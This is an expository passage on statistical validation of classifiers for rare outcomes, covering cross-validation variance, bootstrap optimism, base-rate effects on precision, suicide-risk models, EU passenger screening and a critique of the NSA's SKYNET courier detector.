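Researchers often calculate a margin of error for a cross-validated result by treating the test results as independent. Bates and colleagues tried this with a penalised logistic regression on 90 simulated cases with 1,000 features, four of which were useful. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target.

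The results are not independent because the same couriers train several of the classifiers. An unusual courier in the training data can affect the scores of sixteen others. If there are n test results in K folds, the variance of their average is

a₁/n + (n/K − 1)a₂/n + (n − n/K)a₃/n,

where a₁ is the variance of a single result, a₂ is the covariance of two results in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two results in different folds. For twenty couriers in five folds, the weights on these three terms are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Because the covariances have so much weight, even a small correlation matters. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of results would nearly double the variance, raising the standard error in the courier example from 0.09 to 0.13. For the same reason, the exact binomial interval for 15 catches out of 20, which runs from 51% to 91%, is probably too narrow.

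The investigator cannot simply measure these covariances from her results. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of the variance from a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for all distributions. This is partly because an error shared by all the folds moves every result in the same direction, so it does not change the spread between them.

Repeating cross-validation with new folds does not help much with this. It makes the estimate more stable by averaging out split noise, but every repetition uses the same twenty couriers. O'Connell and Speiser pointed out that the spread between repetitions measures only the split noise. If a hundred repetitions give sensitivities between 72% and 78%, the true value may still lie outside that range.

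O'Connell and Speiser also showed that the terms the usual formula omits can be negative, so the usual interval is not always too narrow. In one of their simulations, those terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance. Bates and colleagues proposed repeatedly running cross-validation inside subsets of the data and comparing each estimate with results on a fold outside the subset. Their method gave intervals with about the right coverage in many of their examples, but it requires training many more classifiers. With four couriers in each outside fold, the comparisons would be very noisy.

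### Leaks between the folds

Cross-validation is a fair test only if, in each round, the investigator repeats every step that uses the labels. Suppose she starts with the 1,000 useless yes-or-no features from the first section, each true of half the population. The best of them will typically be true of about seventeen of her twenty couriers. If she picks that feature using all twenty and then cross-validates a rule based on it, the rule will still catch seventeen, for an apparent sensitivity of 85%. If she instead picks the best feature in each round using only the sixteen training couriers, it will be true of half the held-out couriers on average, correctly showing that the rule is no better than chance.

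Picking the version of a classifier with the best cross-validated score inflates the result, as it does on a held-out test set. The usual solution is to run a second cross-validation inside the first. In each outer round, the builder sets aside four couriers, tunes the classifier by cross-validation on the other sixteen, and tests only the chosen version on the four. This keeps the choice of version from inflating the estimate. But with four inner folds, he trains each version he compares on only twelve couriers at a time, so he may choose one that suits twelve couriers better than twenty. The second cross-validation also does not correct the bias in leave-one-out. Austin and colleagues still found AUROCs below 0.5 on random data when they used leave-one-out for the outer rounds.

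Related cases must also stay in the same fold, just as they must stay on one side of a single train-test split. Copying positives before making the folds breaks this rule and inflates the performance estimate, because a copy can end up in the training data while the original is in the test data.

### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

In the bootstrap, the investigator trains the classifier on all twenty couriers, tests it on the same twenty, and then estimates how much this test overstates the classifier's performance. To make this estimate, she draws cases at random from her data, putting each one back after drawing it, until she has a new sample as large as the original. Some couriers will appear two or three times and others not at all.

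The researcher trains a classifier on the bootstrap sample and tests it on both that sample and the original data. The difference in performance is an estimate of the optimism. She repeats the process several hundred times, averages the differences, and subtracts the average from the apparent performance of the classifier trained on all the original data. If that classifier has an apparent AUROC of 0.95, and the bootstrap classifiers average 0.96 on their own samples and 0.89 on the original data, the optimism is 0.07 and the corrected AUROC is 0.88.

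The weakness is that the bootstrap classifier is tested on the original cases, and on average about 63% of them were also in its training sample. Suppose a classifier memorises its training data, so that it detects every courier it was trained on and half of all others. Its true sensitivity is 50%, but when it is trained on all twenty couriers, its apparent sensitivity is 100%. A bootstrap sample of twenty contains about 12.8 different couriers on average. The classifier trained on that sample detects all of those and half of the other 7.2, or 16.4 of the original twenty (82%). The estimated optimism is therefore only 18 percentage points, and the corrected sensitivity is 82% instead of 50%.

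A logistic regression with a handful of features has little capacity to memorise cases, so testing it on cases it was trained on raises its score much less. Earlier studies had found the correction reliable for such models in small samples where at least 1% of cases had the outcome. Medical statisticians often recommend it on that basis.

### A test on 9.6 million visits

Coley and colleagues checked whether the recommendation still holds for a flexible model and a very rare outcome. Using the mental-health records described earlier, they trained random forests to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit. They developed the models on 9,610,318 visits from 2009 to 2014, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. To see how well each validation method had predicted future performance, they tested the models on 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017, of which 710 preceded a suicide.

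The split-sample method used half of the patients for training and the other half for testing, keeping each person's visits together. The other two methods used everyone for training and estimated performance with five-fold cross-validation or 500 bootstrap samples. The sensitivities in the table are for a threshold set to flag the riskiest 10% of visits.

| Method | Estimated AUROC | AUROC on later visits | Estimated sensitivity | Sensitivity on later visits |
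|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split sample | 0.846 | 0.814 | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.811 | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.878 | 0.811 | 63.2% | 53.0% |

Cross-validation came closest to the AUROC on later visits, and the bootstrap's estimate was too high. The bootstrap's 95% interval (0.861 to 0.890) was entirely above the interval for later visits (0.768 to 0.849). All three methods overestimated precision, partly because suicide was less common in the later period. At the same threshold, cross-validation overestimated precision by about a third and the bootstrap by about two-thirds. A team relying on the bootstrap would also have concluded that training on everyone gave a better model than training on half, although the two models did equally well on later visits.

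Coley and colleagues suspected that the overlap between the bootstrap samples and the original data caused the failure, but they did not test this directly. Each final branch of a tree trained on all the data had to contain at least 50,000 visits, about twelve of which would precede a suicide at the average rate, so the forests were not memorising individual visits. A forest can still fit chance patterns in groups that size, and when the bootstrap tests it on the original data, most of those visits were also in its training sample. The study used one dataset and one kind of model, so it could not separate the effects of the algorithm, the low base rate, the sample size and the number of predictors.

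Some of the gap between the estimates and later performance may also be due to changes in the patients, which no method of internal validation could have predicted. For example, the share of visits by patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, rose from 4% to 11%.

The study provides little evidence about projects with only a dozen positives. Half of its development data still contained over a thousand positive visits, which explains why training on only that half did no visible harm to the model. A builder with twelve positives would lose much more by training on six. The accuracy of cross-validation in this study also depended on having 2,318 positives to average over. With twelve, its estimates might be right on average but far off in any one project. The results give a builder reason to distrust the bootstrap correction for a flexible model, but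 not for a simple regression on a small sample.

Reps and colleagues found larger errors in internal performance estimates when there were fewer positives. They developed models for 21 outcomes in about 500,000 patients with depression, using eight combinations of test sets and cross-validation, then tested the models in a second insurance database. For outcomes with fewer than 1,000 cases, the internal AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than the external one. For outcomes with at least 5,000 cases, designs that used cross-validation gave internal AUROCs close to the external ones. But the patients in the first database were under 65 and most of those in the second were 65 or older, so part of the gap may come from the change in population rather than the validation method.

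### Rare diseases in two folds

Patel and Jha (2026), in *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy*, show that cross-validation can do little when there are too few independent positives. Patients swallow a small camera that films the bowel, and a classifier sorts the frames into normal tissue and various kinds of disease. One of their two datasets has 47,238 labelled frames from only 43 videos. Frames from the same video look alike, so they have to stay in the same fold.

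The dataset is officially split into two folds, so each classifier learned from roughly half of the patients. Only about seven videos in each test fold contained any of the three rarest findings. The second dataset has millions of frames but only 80 videos. Its rarest disease appeared in 14 test frames, and the classifier identified none of them.

Patel and Jha tested a method that reconsiders each frame using the rest of the video. In the smaller dataset, it raised the share of rare frames caught by a combination of three classifiers from 3% to 10%. They used the bootstrap to calculate a margin of error rather than to correct for optimism, and they resampled whole videos. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0 to 18 percentage points, so the result was still compatible with no improvement.

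Patel and Jha made forty comparisons between methods across both datasets. Five had intervals that excluded zero, all in the larger dataset. Chance alone would have produced about two if there were no real differences. They acknowledged that two folds gave their significance tests too little power.

They also had to drop three of the fourteen classes in the smaller dataset, because each came from a single patient. Cross-validation, including leave-one-out, can't test such a class, because holding out the only patient leaves the classifier no example to learn from, and training on that patient leaves nobody to test on.

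## Base rates and the number of false alarms

Cross-validation can estimate a classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate. But somebody has to follow up every person the classifier flags, so the investigator also needs to know its precision, which depends on the base rate as well.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a population of N people has a base rate of b, and a classifier has a sensitivity of s and a false-positive rate of f. The population contains bN positives, and the classifier flags sbN of them. It also contains (1 − b)N negatives, and the classifier flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

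precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If a population of 10 million people includes 100 targets, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the targets and about 10,000 other people. Its precision would be 90 in 10,090, or about 0.9%. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, its precision would be much higher in a population where targets were much more common.

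| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged person is a target equal the odds before the test, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, s/f. Here the ratio is 900, so odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 111.

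A flagged person would have an even chance of being a target if the likelihood ratio were 99,999. With 90% sensitivity, that requires a false-positive rate of about 9 per million. Raising sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every target would add only ten true alarms.

The rule of three implies that confirming a false alarm rate of at most 9 per million takes about 333,000 negatives without a single false alarm. A classifier with a true rate of 9 per million would pass that test only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 1 per million would pass about 72% of the time. About three of every 333,000 people drawn at random from the population will be targets, so the investigator must check each flag before counting it as a false alarm.

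A shortage of test positives affects an estimate of precision less than one might expect. The classifier caught eight of ten test couriers, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%. In the population of 10 million, precision would then be between 0.4% and 1.0%, which is low either way. An error in the assumed base rate can matter more, because nobody knows how many targets remain undiscovered. If there are ten targets instead of 100, precision falls to 0.09%.

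### Base-rate fallacies

The most familiar of the several mistakes called the *base-rate fallacy* is to read the false-positive rate as the chance that a flagged person is innocent. The classifier flags only 0.1% of innocent people, but about 10,000 of the 10,090 people it flags, or 99.1%, are innocent. An official who hears the 0.1% figure may wrongly conclude that anyone flagged is 99.9% likely to be a target.

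Researchers make a related mistake when they quote precision from a balanced test set. On 100 targets and 100 other people, the classifier would flag about 90 targets and most likely nobody else, so its precision would appear to be 100%. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) warns about this in case-control studies, in which researchers select one group with the outcome and another without it, often in equal numbers. In one such study in the review, 47% of the 600 children had harmed themselves, and the model's precision was 90%. The average base rate of self-harm was 2.1% in the reviewed studies that followed whole groups of patients. At that base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

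A researcher can correct for a balanced test set by putting the sensitivity and false-positive rate measured on it into the formula with the real base rate. But 100 negatives are far too few to estimate the false-positive rate accurately. Even if none of them sets off a false alarm, the true rate could be 3%, which would mean 300,000 false alarms among 10 million people.

Balanced training data distort predicted probabilities in the same way. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets gives somebody a 90% probability of being a target. That is odds of 9 to 1, which apply where half the population are targets. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the builder has to divide those odds by 99,999, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 11,000. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that builders had corrected for class imbalance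 in 41 of 167 models, and had readjusted only one of the 41 to the original base rate.

A third mistake is to take a high AUROC as proof that a classifier will be useful. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for predicting suicide within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist. Of the patients with scores in the top 5%, about 1 in 385 (0.26%) died by suicide in that time. The ranking was still informative, because visits in that top 5% accounted for 48% of the suicides.

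### Precision-recall curves and the AUROC

Sensitivity, the false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio and the AUROC stay the same when only the proportions of positives and negatives change, but precision, accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve do not. In practice, the kinds of cases may change too. A specialist clinic may see more patients with a disease than a family doctor, and also more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* notes that even likelihood ratios can vary with the base rate.

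Researchers disagree about which measures to report for rare targets. Pinker recommended the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because each point on the curve shows clinicians both the sensitivity and the precision at one threshold. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) preferred the AUROC and calibration. They objected that precision depends heavily on the chosen threshold, and that the right threshold depends on the patient and the treatment.

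The area under the precision-recall curve is hard to compare across populations because a random ranking has an area about equal to the base rate. In Pinker's simulation, the area was 0.12 at a base rate of 2.5%, nearly five times that of a random ranking, and 0.75 at a base rate of 50%, only one and a half times that of a random ranking.

The AUROC has a different weakness. It gives weight to thresholds that flag too many people to be practical. For example, two classifiers might each rank 10 million people, 100 of whom are targets. One ranks 30 targets above everybody else and scatters the other 70 at random. The other scatters all 100 at random through the top 70% of the ranking. Both have an AUROC of 0.65, but the first 30 people on the first list are all targets, while the first 30 on the second almost certainly include none.

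The AUROC is suitable for comparing how well classifiers separate positives from negatives when their test populations have different base rates. An agency deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know its precision and sensitivity, calculated for the agency's own base rate and at a threshold that produces no more alarms than the agency can investigate.

### Terrorists and air passengers

In *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, Sageman (2021) estimated that each year about three people per 100 million in Western countries become "global neojihadis", Sageman's term for the people behind transnational jihadist terrorism. At that base rate, the classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 37,000 false alarms for every true one. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be 2.7 per 100 million. Confirming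 that rate would require testing about 111 million negatives without a false alarm, which is more than the entire population of 100 million.

Sageman argued that the false positives are mostly open sympathisers who never turn to violence. If so, an indicator can have a low false-positive rate in the general population and still flag a large share of sympathisers. He warned that pursuing them diverts resources from real threats and leads to unfair harassment and even prosecution. The estimate covers one kind of terrorism and counts only new recruits, so the base rate for all active terrorists would be higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to bring the example near even odds.

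European governments screen air passengers on a similar principle. Under a 2016 directive, a national unit compares each passenger's booking data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out unknown suspects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) reviewed the system in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group. The court noted that when staff checked the automatic matches in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six of the people identified had been matched wrongly.

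Precision was therefore at most about 17%, which is far higher than in the terrorism example. The directive covers serious crime as well as terrorism, and looking for people already on a list is easier than recognising unknown ones. The figure combines both kinds of search, so the precision of the criteria alone could be much lower. A match that survived the check gave the authorities a reason to consider acting, but did not establish that the passenger had committed a crime.

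The Court upheld the directive, provided that its terms are read strictly. It accepted that false positives made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because the searches had already identified passengers who posed a risk. It held that suitability depended essentially on people checking the matches properly. The unit may pass a passenger's data to other authorities only after an individual review, and it must regularly revise its criteria to reduce false positives.

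The judgment also bars self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights on them, "without human intervention or review". The Court reasoned that people might be unable to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review pointless and prevent the passenger from challenging the result. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, read this as a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms. The wording is narrower, since a classifier trained once and then frozen does not change its own criteria. The Court's concern about opacity could still apply to such a classifier.

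In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticised the Court for not addressing the base-rate problem, although participants had raised it at the hearing. The judgment sets no limit on the number of false positives. They also doubted that officials facing thousands of false matches could review each one meaningfully.

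### Suicide prediction

Suicide is much more common than terrorism, but still so rare that most alarms are false. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, models for predicting suicide had an average sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 5%. At those studies' average base rate of 0.7%, precision was 6%. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have a precision of 0.1%. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment.

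This agrees with a 2019 review, quoted in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, that put the models' accuracy in predicting a future event "near 0". The article calculates that a model would need a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a patient's risk from 1% to 10%, and a ratio of 99 to raise it to 50%. Spittal and colleagues found average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9.

The US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme uses such a model to rank all the administration's patients by risk each month, and offers extra care to the top 0.1%. This was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* estimated the model's precision for suicide at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and found that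 it missed 98.1% of the deaths. The top group therefore included 1.9% of the deaths, about nineteen times the share expected in a random 0.1% of patients.

### When low precision is acceptable

The lowest acceptable precision depends on the benefit of finding a target and the harm of a false alarm. If finding a target brings benefit B and a false alarm does harm H, following up flagged cases is worthwhile when the number of true alarms times B exceeds the number of false alarms times H. With 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, B must be more than about 111 times H. Phoning people flagged as at risk of suicide may easily meet that condition, but arresting suspected couriers would not if an arrest seriously harms an innocent person.

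Seyedsalehi and Fazel made this argument for suicide prediction, citing a cost study of American primary-care patients that modelled a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate. Helping flagged patients make a safety plan, with follow-up telephone calls, was cost-effective when precision was at least 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for deaths. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the minimums were 1.7% and 0.2%. In the outpatient study, 0.26% of high-scoring patients died within 90 days. That is above both minimums for deaths, but the comparison is rough because those patients were seeing mental health specialists.

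They also rejected the idea that a model has to sort people into high and low risk. A doctor can combine an estimated probability with what she knows about the patient and choose a different threshold for a phone call than for a hospital admission. Pinker similarly noted that a 40% chance of death within a day would be informative about a hospital patient if the average was 2.3%. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues said the evidence does not support pessimism about suicide prediction, citing a median AUROC of 0.81 for models tested on new groups of patients. An AUROC of 0.81 is compatible with the low precision that Spittal and colleagues found.

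Spittal and colleagues replied that a model that misses more than half of the cases directs expensive care mostly to the wrong people. They recommended assessing every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, and worried that a low score could be falsely reassuring. The disagreement is partly about resources. A hospital that can give every patient effective care does not need a ranking, but if it has places for only one patient in twenty, a ranking that puts 48% of the deaths in the top 5% is much better than choosing patients at random, provided that staff keep giving everyone else ordinary care.

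The ranking's accuracy does not show whether acting on it saves lives. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study measuring how using a suicide model affects patients' outcomes. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, cited an earlier evaluation that found fewer non-fatal attempts under REACH VET but no association with suicide deaths.

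The case for accepting low precision is stronger in newborn screening, where a laboratory tests a few drops of every baby's blood for rare disorders. A false alarm usually leads to another test that can rule the disorder out, whereas a missed disorder may do lasting harm. According to *A 25-Year Retrospective on Bavaria’s Newborn Screening Programme*, about 400 of every 100,000 babies tested positive in 2022 and 2023, and doctors confirmed a disorder in 133 of them. Precision was about 33%, compared with 12% over the programme's whole history. *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, however, describes the anxiety that false alarms cause families, and recommends running a second test on the same blood sample before telling the parents.

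Estimates of precision can also be very unstable when a programme finds only a few cases, because a handful of false positives can change them greatly. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, on screening for an inherited muscle-wasting disease, lists fifteen studies with a precision of 100% and eleven others with values from 4% to 95%.

### Adding a second test

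A second test can remove most false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the investigator follows her classifier with a check that catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other people. The check flags about 85 of the 90 targets that reach it and 100 of the 10,000 others. Precision rises from 0.9% to 46%, but the check misses about five targets.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms are aid workers, who travel and make phone calls much as couriers do. If the check relies on the same travel and phone records, it may flag all 2,000 again, along with 1% of the other 8,000. The investigator would then have about 85 targets and 2,080 false alarms, a precision of about 4%. Precision would still be about 4% if the check cleared all of the other 8,000.

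Testing the check on a random sample of negatives would not reveal the problem. The 2,000 aid workers make up only 0.02% of the population, so the measured false-positive rate would be about 1% in both examples. The investigator has to test the check on people the classifier wrongly flagged. If it clears all 300 people in such a sample, she can conclude that it would fail to clear fewer than about 1% of such people. To find 300, she has to run the classifier on about 300,000 negatives, so a second stage does not reduce the number of negatives she needs, but only 300 of them have to go through the more expensive check.

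*Harnessing Next-Generation Sequencing as a Timely and Accurate Second-Tier Screening Test* covers 22,883 blood samples from a newborn screening programme. A chemical test flagged 421 of them, and a follow-up genetic test narrowed these to seven babies for a specialist to examine. Three had a disorder, so the genetic test raised precision from 0.7% (3 of 421) to 43% (3 of 7). With only seven referrals, the 43% is uncertain, and its exact 95% confidence interval is 10% to 82%.

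All four remaining false alarms were carriers, who have one faulty copy of a gene but not the disease. One faulty copy may slightly disturb a baby's blood chemistry, and it also shows up in a genetic test, which would explain why both tests flagged the same healthy babies. A specialist could still tell the carriers from the sick babies by examining them further.

Human review of air passengers works as a second test only to the extent that the reviewer has information beyond the booking data that triggered the match. A reviewer who sees only that data is likely to find the same innocent passenger suspicious. Thönnes and Vavoula also warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendation, which would make the reviewer even more likely to repeat the computer's errors.

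## Doubtful labels: the NSA's courier detector

Error rates are only as trustworthy as the labels used to calculate them, and for rare targets many of the labels are guesses. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tested its courier detector on seven phone identities that it attributed to couriers and 100,000 phones whose owners it had not checked.

### How the agency tested the detector

In slides titled *SKYNET*, dated 5 June 2012, NSA analysts asked whether they could use a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders to find other phones that were used in similar ways. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

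The analysts used metadata, which recorded where a phone was and which numbers it exchanged calls with, but not what anyone said. They turned these records into 80 features describing each phone user's daily routine, contacts and travel. The population was about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. In early experiments, the miss rate and the false-positive rate were equal, at between 10% and 20%. The detector did much worse when the analysts restricted the negatives to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, the phones it would have to sort in use. The earlier negatives had presumably been easier to tell apart from couriers.

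The analysts then tried a random forest. They held out each of the seven phone identities in turn, trained the forest to distinguish the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the one held out. They assumed the 100,000 random phones were negatives. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18%.

To get more positives for training, the NSA collected mobile numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data reduced the false-positive rate to 0.008% at the same miss rate.

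The analysts also reported the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's rank among the test phones. Finally, they ran the forests on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top 100 and top 500 were *tasked*, meaning the agency was already targeting them for surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union's copy of the slides has the clearest version of the NSA results.

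| Detector | False-positive rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked phones in top 100 | Tasked phones in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 6 | 21 |

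### What seven couriers can show

With seven couriers, a 50% miss rate means the forest caught three or four. If it caught four, the exact 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 18% to 90%, so it might miss most couriers or hardly any.

Even that interval assumes seven independent couriers. The companion slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), list frequently swapping SIM cards and handsets as suspicious, so one courier could have had two of the seven identities. If so, the forest could have learned his habits from one identity and recognised them in the other. The analysts also compared several detectors on the same seven identities and highlighted the best, which tends to overstate its performance. The leave-one-out bias described earlier would at most have made the forest look slightly worse.

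A false-positive rate of 0.18% is 180 phones in 100,000, or 99,000 in 55 million. A rate of 0.008% is 8 in 100,000, or 4,400 in 55 million. A count of eight has a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 16, which corresponds to 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones.

This interval accounts for chance in the random sample of phones but not in which couriers the agency knew. The analysts fixed the miss rate at 50%, so the middle courier's score determined the threshold. Seven different couriers would have had a different middle score, and the false-positive rate at that score could have been much higher or lower.

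Nobody knows how many of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. If 100 did and the random forest caught half of them, its precision would have been about 1.1% with 4,400 false alarms and 0.05% with 99,000.

The slides concentrate on the 500 highest-scoring phones, and the analysts did not propose following up every phone above the threshold. But 500 phones in 55 million is fewer than one in 100,000, so the test sample probably contained only about one phone with a score that high. The test therefore provided almost no information about the part of the ranking the analysts examined.

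The mean reciprocal rank suggests that new couriers would often have fallen below the top 500. If any of the seven couriers had outranked all 100,000 random phones, that courier's reciprocal rank would have been 1 and the average would have been at least 1/7. The averages in the two tests were 1/9.9 and 1/14, so every courier ranked below at least one random phone. One phone in 100,000 corresponds to about 550 in 55 million.

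The closing slide gives the mean reciprocal rank as about 1/10, although the middle courier in the same test ranked below about 180 random phones. Mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the few best results, so it doesn't show where a typical courier ranked. One courier in second place and another in fifth would be enough to produce an average of 1/10. Adding the phones from reports made this measure worse, even though the false-positive rate at the middle courier's score fell sharply. With so few couriers, it is hard to know which change to believe.

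### Past suspicion as confirmation

The analysts took the 21 tasked phones in the top 500 as a sign that they were "on the right track". The forest trained only on known couriers put one tasked phone in the top 100, where a random ranking would have put 0.13 on average. The slides describe this as a sevenfold improvement, but a random ranking would put at least one tasked phone in the top 100 about 12% of the time.

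After the analysts added the phones from reports, six of the top 100 phones were tasked. That is too many to be luck, so the forest was clearly finding phones that interested the agency. But the random baseline implies that about 70,000 of the 55 million phones were tasked, and most of their owners cannot have been couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the top-hits list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

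The agency's earlier suspicions may also have shaped the training data and the check. An intelligence report about a courier is likely to mention phones that the agency was already watching. The slides do not mention removing those phones from the population of 55 million, so some of the 21 could have been training examples.

Other tasked phones could have ranked highly because the patterns the forest learned were the ones that had made analysts suspicious of them. The companion slides list questions analysts were already asking, such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month. The analysts chose phones from reports partly for their travel patterns, trained the forest on travel features, and then noted that it had found many untasked phones with "interesting travel patterns". A detector that only reproduced the analysts' idea of a courier would have passed this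 check even if that idea was wrong.

The highest-scoring phone that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide lists his employer as Al Jazeera and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He denied belonging to either group. The slide also gives his ID number from a government database of people suspected of links to terrorism, so he was apparently under suspicion before the detector flagged him.

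Someone who trusted the database would count Zaidan as a success, although a journalist who reports on militants may travel and make calls much as a courier does. The slides include no evidence for the label, and the agency declined to explain it. In a fair test, investigators would have looked into a sample of the top-scoring phones without relying on the reasons for earlier suspicion. The slides report no such follow-up.

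### The criticism and the replies

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in a 2016 interview with Ars Technica. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, he said the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it had used the same records for training and testing. The article added that the agency did not appear to have tested the system on new data.

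This is wrong for the couriers. The slides describe holding out each identity, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explained that the agency trained on six known terrorists and then looked for the seventh.

Ball's objection could still apply to the negatives. The slides describe the 100,000 random phones as test phones, but they also describe training the forest on 100,000 random phones and don't mention holding any back. A random forest can fit its training cases very closely, so it would give most of its training negatives low scores. If the analysts trained and tested on the same phones, the true false-positive rate was probably higher than 0.008%, which would mean more than 4,400 false alarms.

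Ball was more measured with SC Magazine, calling random forests a good algorithm but saying that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The slides support this version of the criticism. They are also fairly cautious, calling the results preliminary and describing the tasked phones at the top as "hopefully indicative" of good performance in the field.

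The slides do not show that anybody died because of the detector's output, although some coverage suggested that it might have selected people for drone strikes. The Intercept cited other leaked documents showing that metadata often helped to identify drone targets, and quoted former NSA director Michael Hayden's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". Both are evidence about American practice in general, not about this detector.

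Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it unlikely that such a program chose targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders treated its output as one of several sources of intelligence. It also noted that Martin Robbins of The Guardian had questioned whether the output informed targeting at all. The companion slides list the courier models among many other analytical tools and call for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the results, which supports the idea of human review. An error could still have done harm by strengthening the case against an innocent person. Just Security observed that outsiders cannot know how much weight the results carried without more openness from the government.

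### Known positives are the ones investigators caught

The agency could include only couriers it had identified, so the seven were not a random sample of all couriers. The slides do not explain how it found them. If it identified some of them by their travel or phone habits, couriers with different habits would be missing from both the training data and the test.

Suppose there are 100 couriers, of whom 40 travel between cities every week and 60 seldom travel. A detector catches 80% of the frequent travellers and 20% of the others, so its true sensitivity is 44%. Investigators have identified 12 of the frequent travellers and three of the others. On those 15 known couriers, the detector's expected sensitivity is 68%. Finding more couriers in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 68%, making investigators more confident in the wrong figure.

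She could correct the estimate if she knew how likely investigators were to identify each kind of courier. She would count each known traveller as 40/12, or about 3.3, couriers and each of the other known couriers as 20, which brings the expected estimate back to 44%. But she rarely knows these probabilities, and three people would account for 60% of the weight in the corrected estimate. If investigators had never caught a courier who seldom travels, she could not use weighting to find out that the detector misses most such couriers.

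In the ideal case, which statisticians call *selected completely at random*, every positive has the same chance of becoming a known positive, whatever its features. This is hard to believe of people who hide, because those who hide best are the least likely to be in the sample. It is also doubtful for the porphyria patients described earlier, who had all reached a referral centre and received a diagnosis. The agency deliberately broke the condition with its travel filter, which excluded phones without "interesting" travel from the training data.

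### Positives hidden among the assumed negatives

Treating unchecked cases as negatives is sometimes harmless. If there were 100 undiscovered couriers among 55 million phones, a random sample of 100,000 would contain 0.18 of them on average. The assumption causes more problems when hidden positives are more common, or when the detector's actual false-positive rate is so low that a few hidden positives make up much of what it flags.

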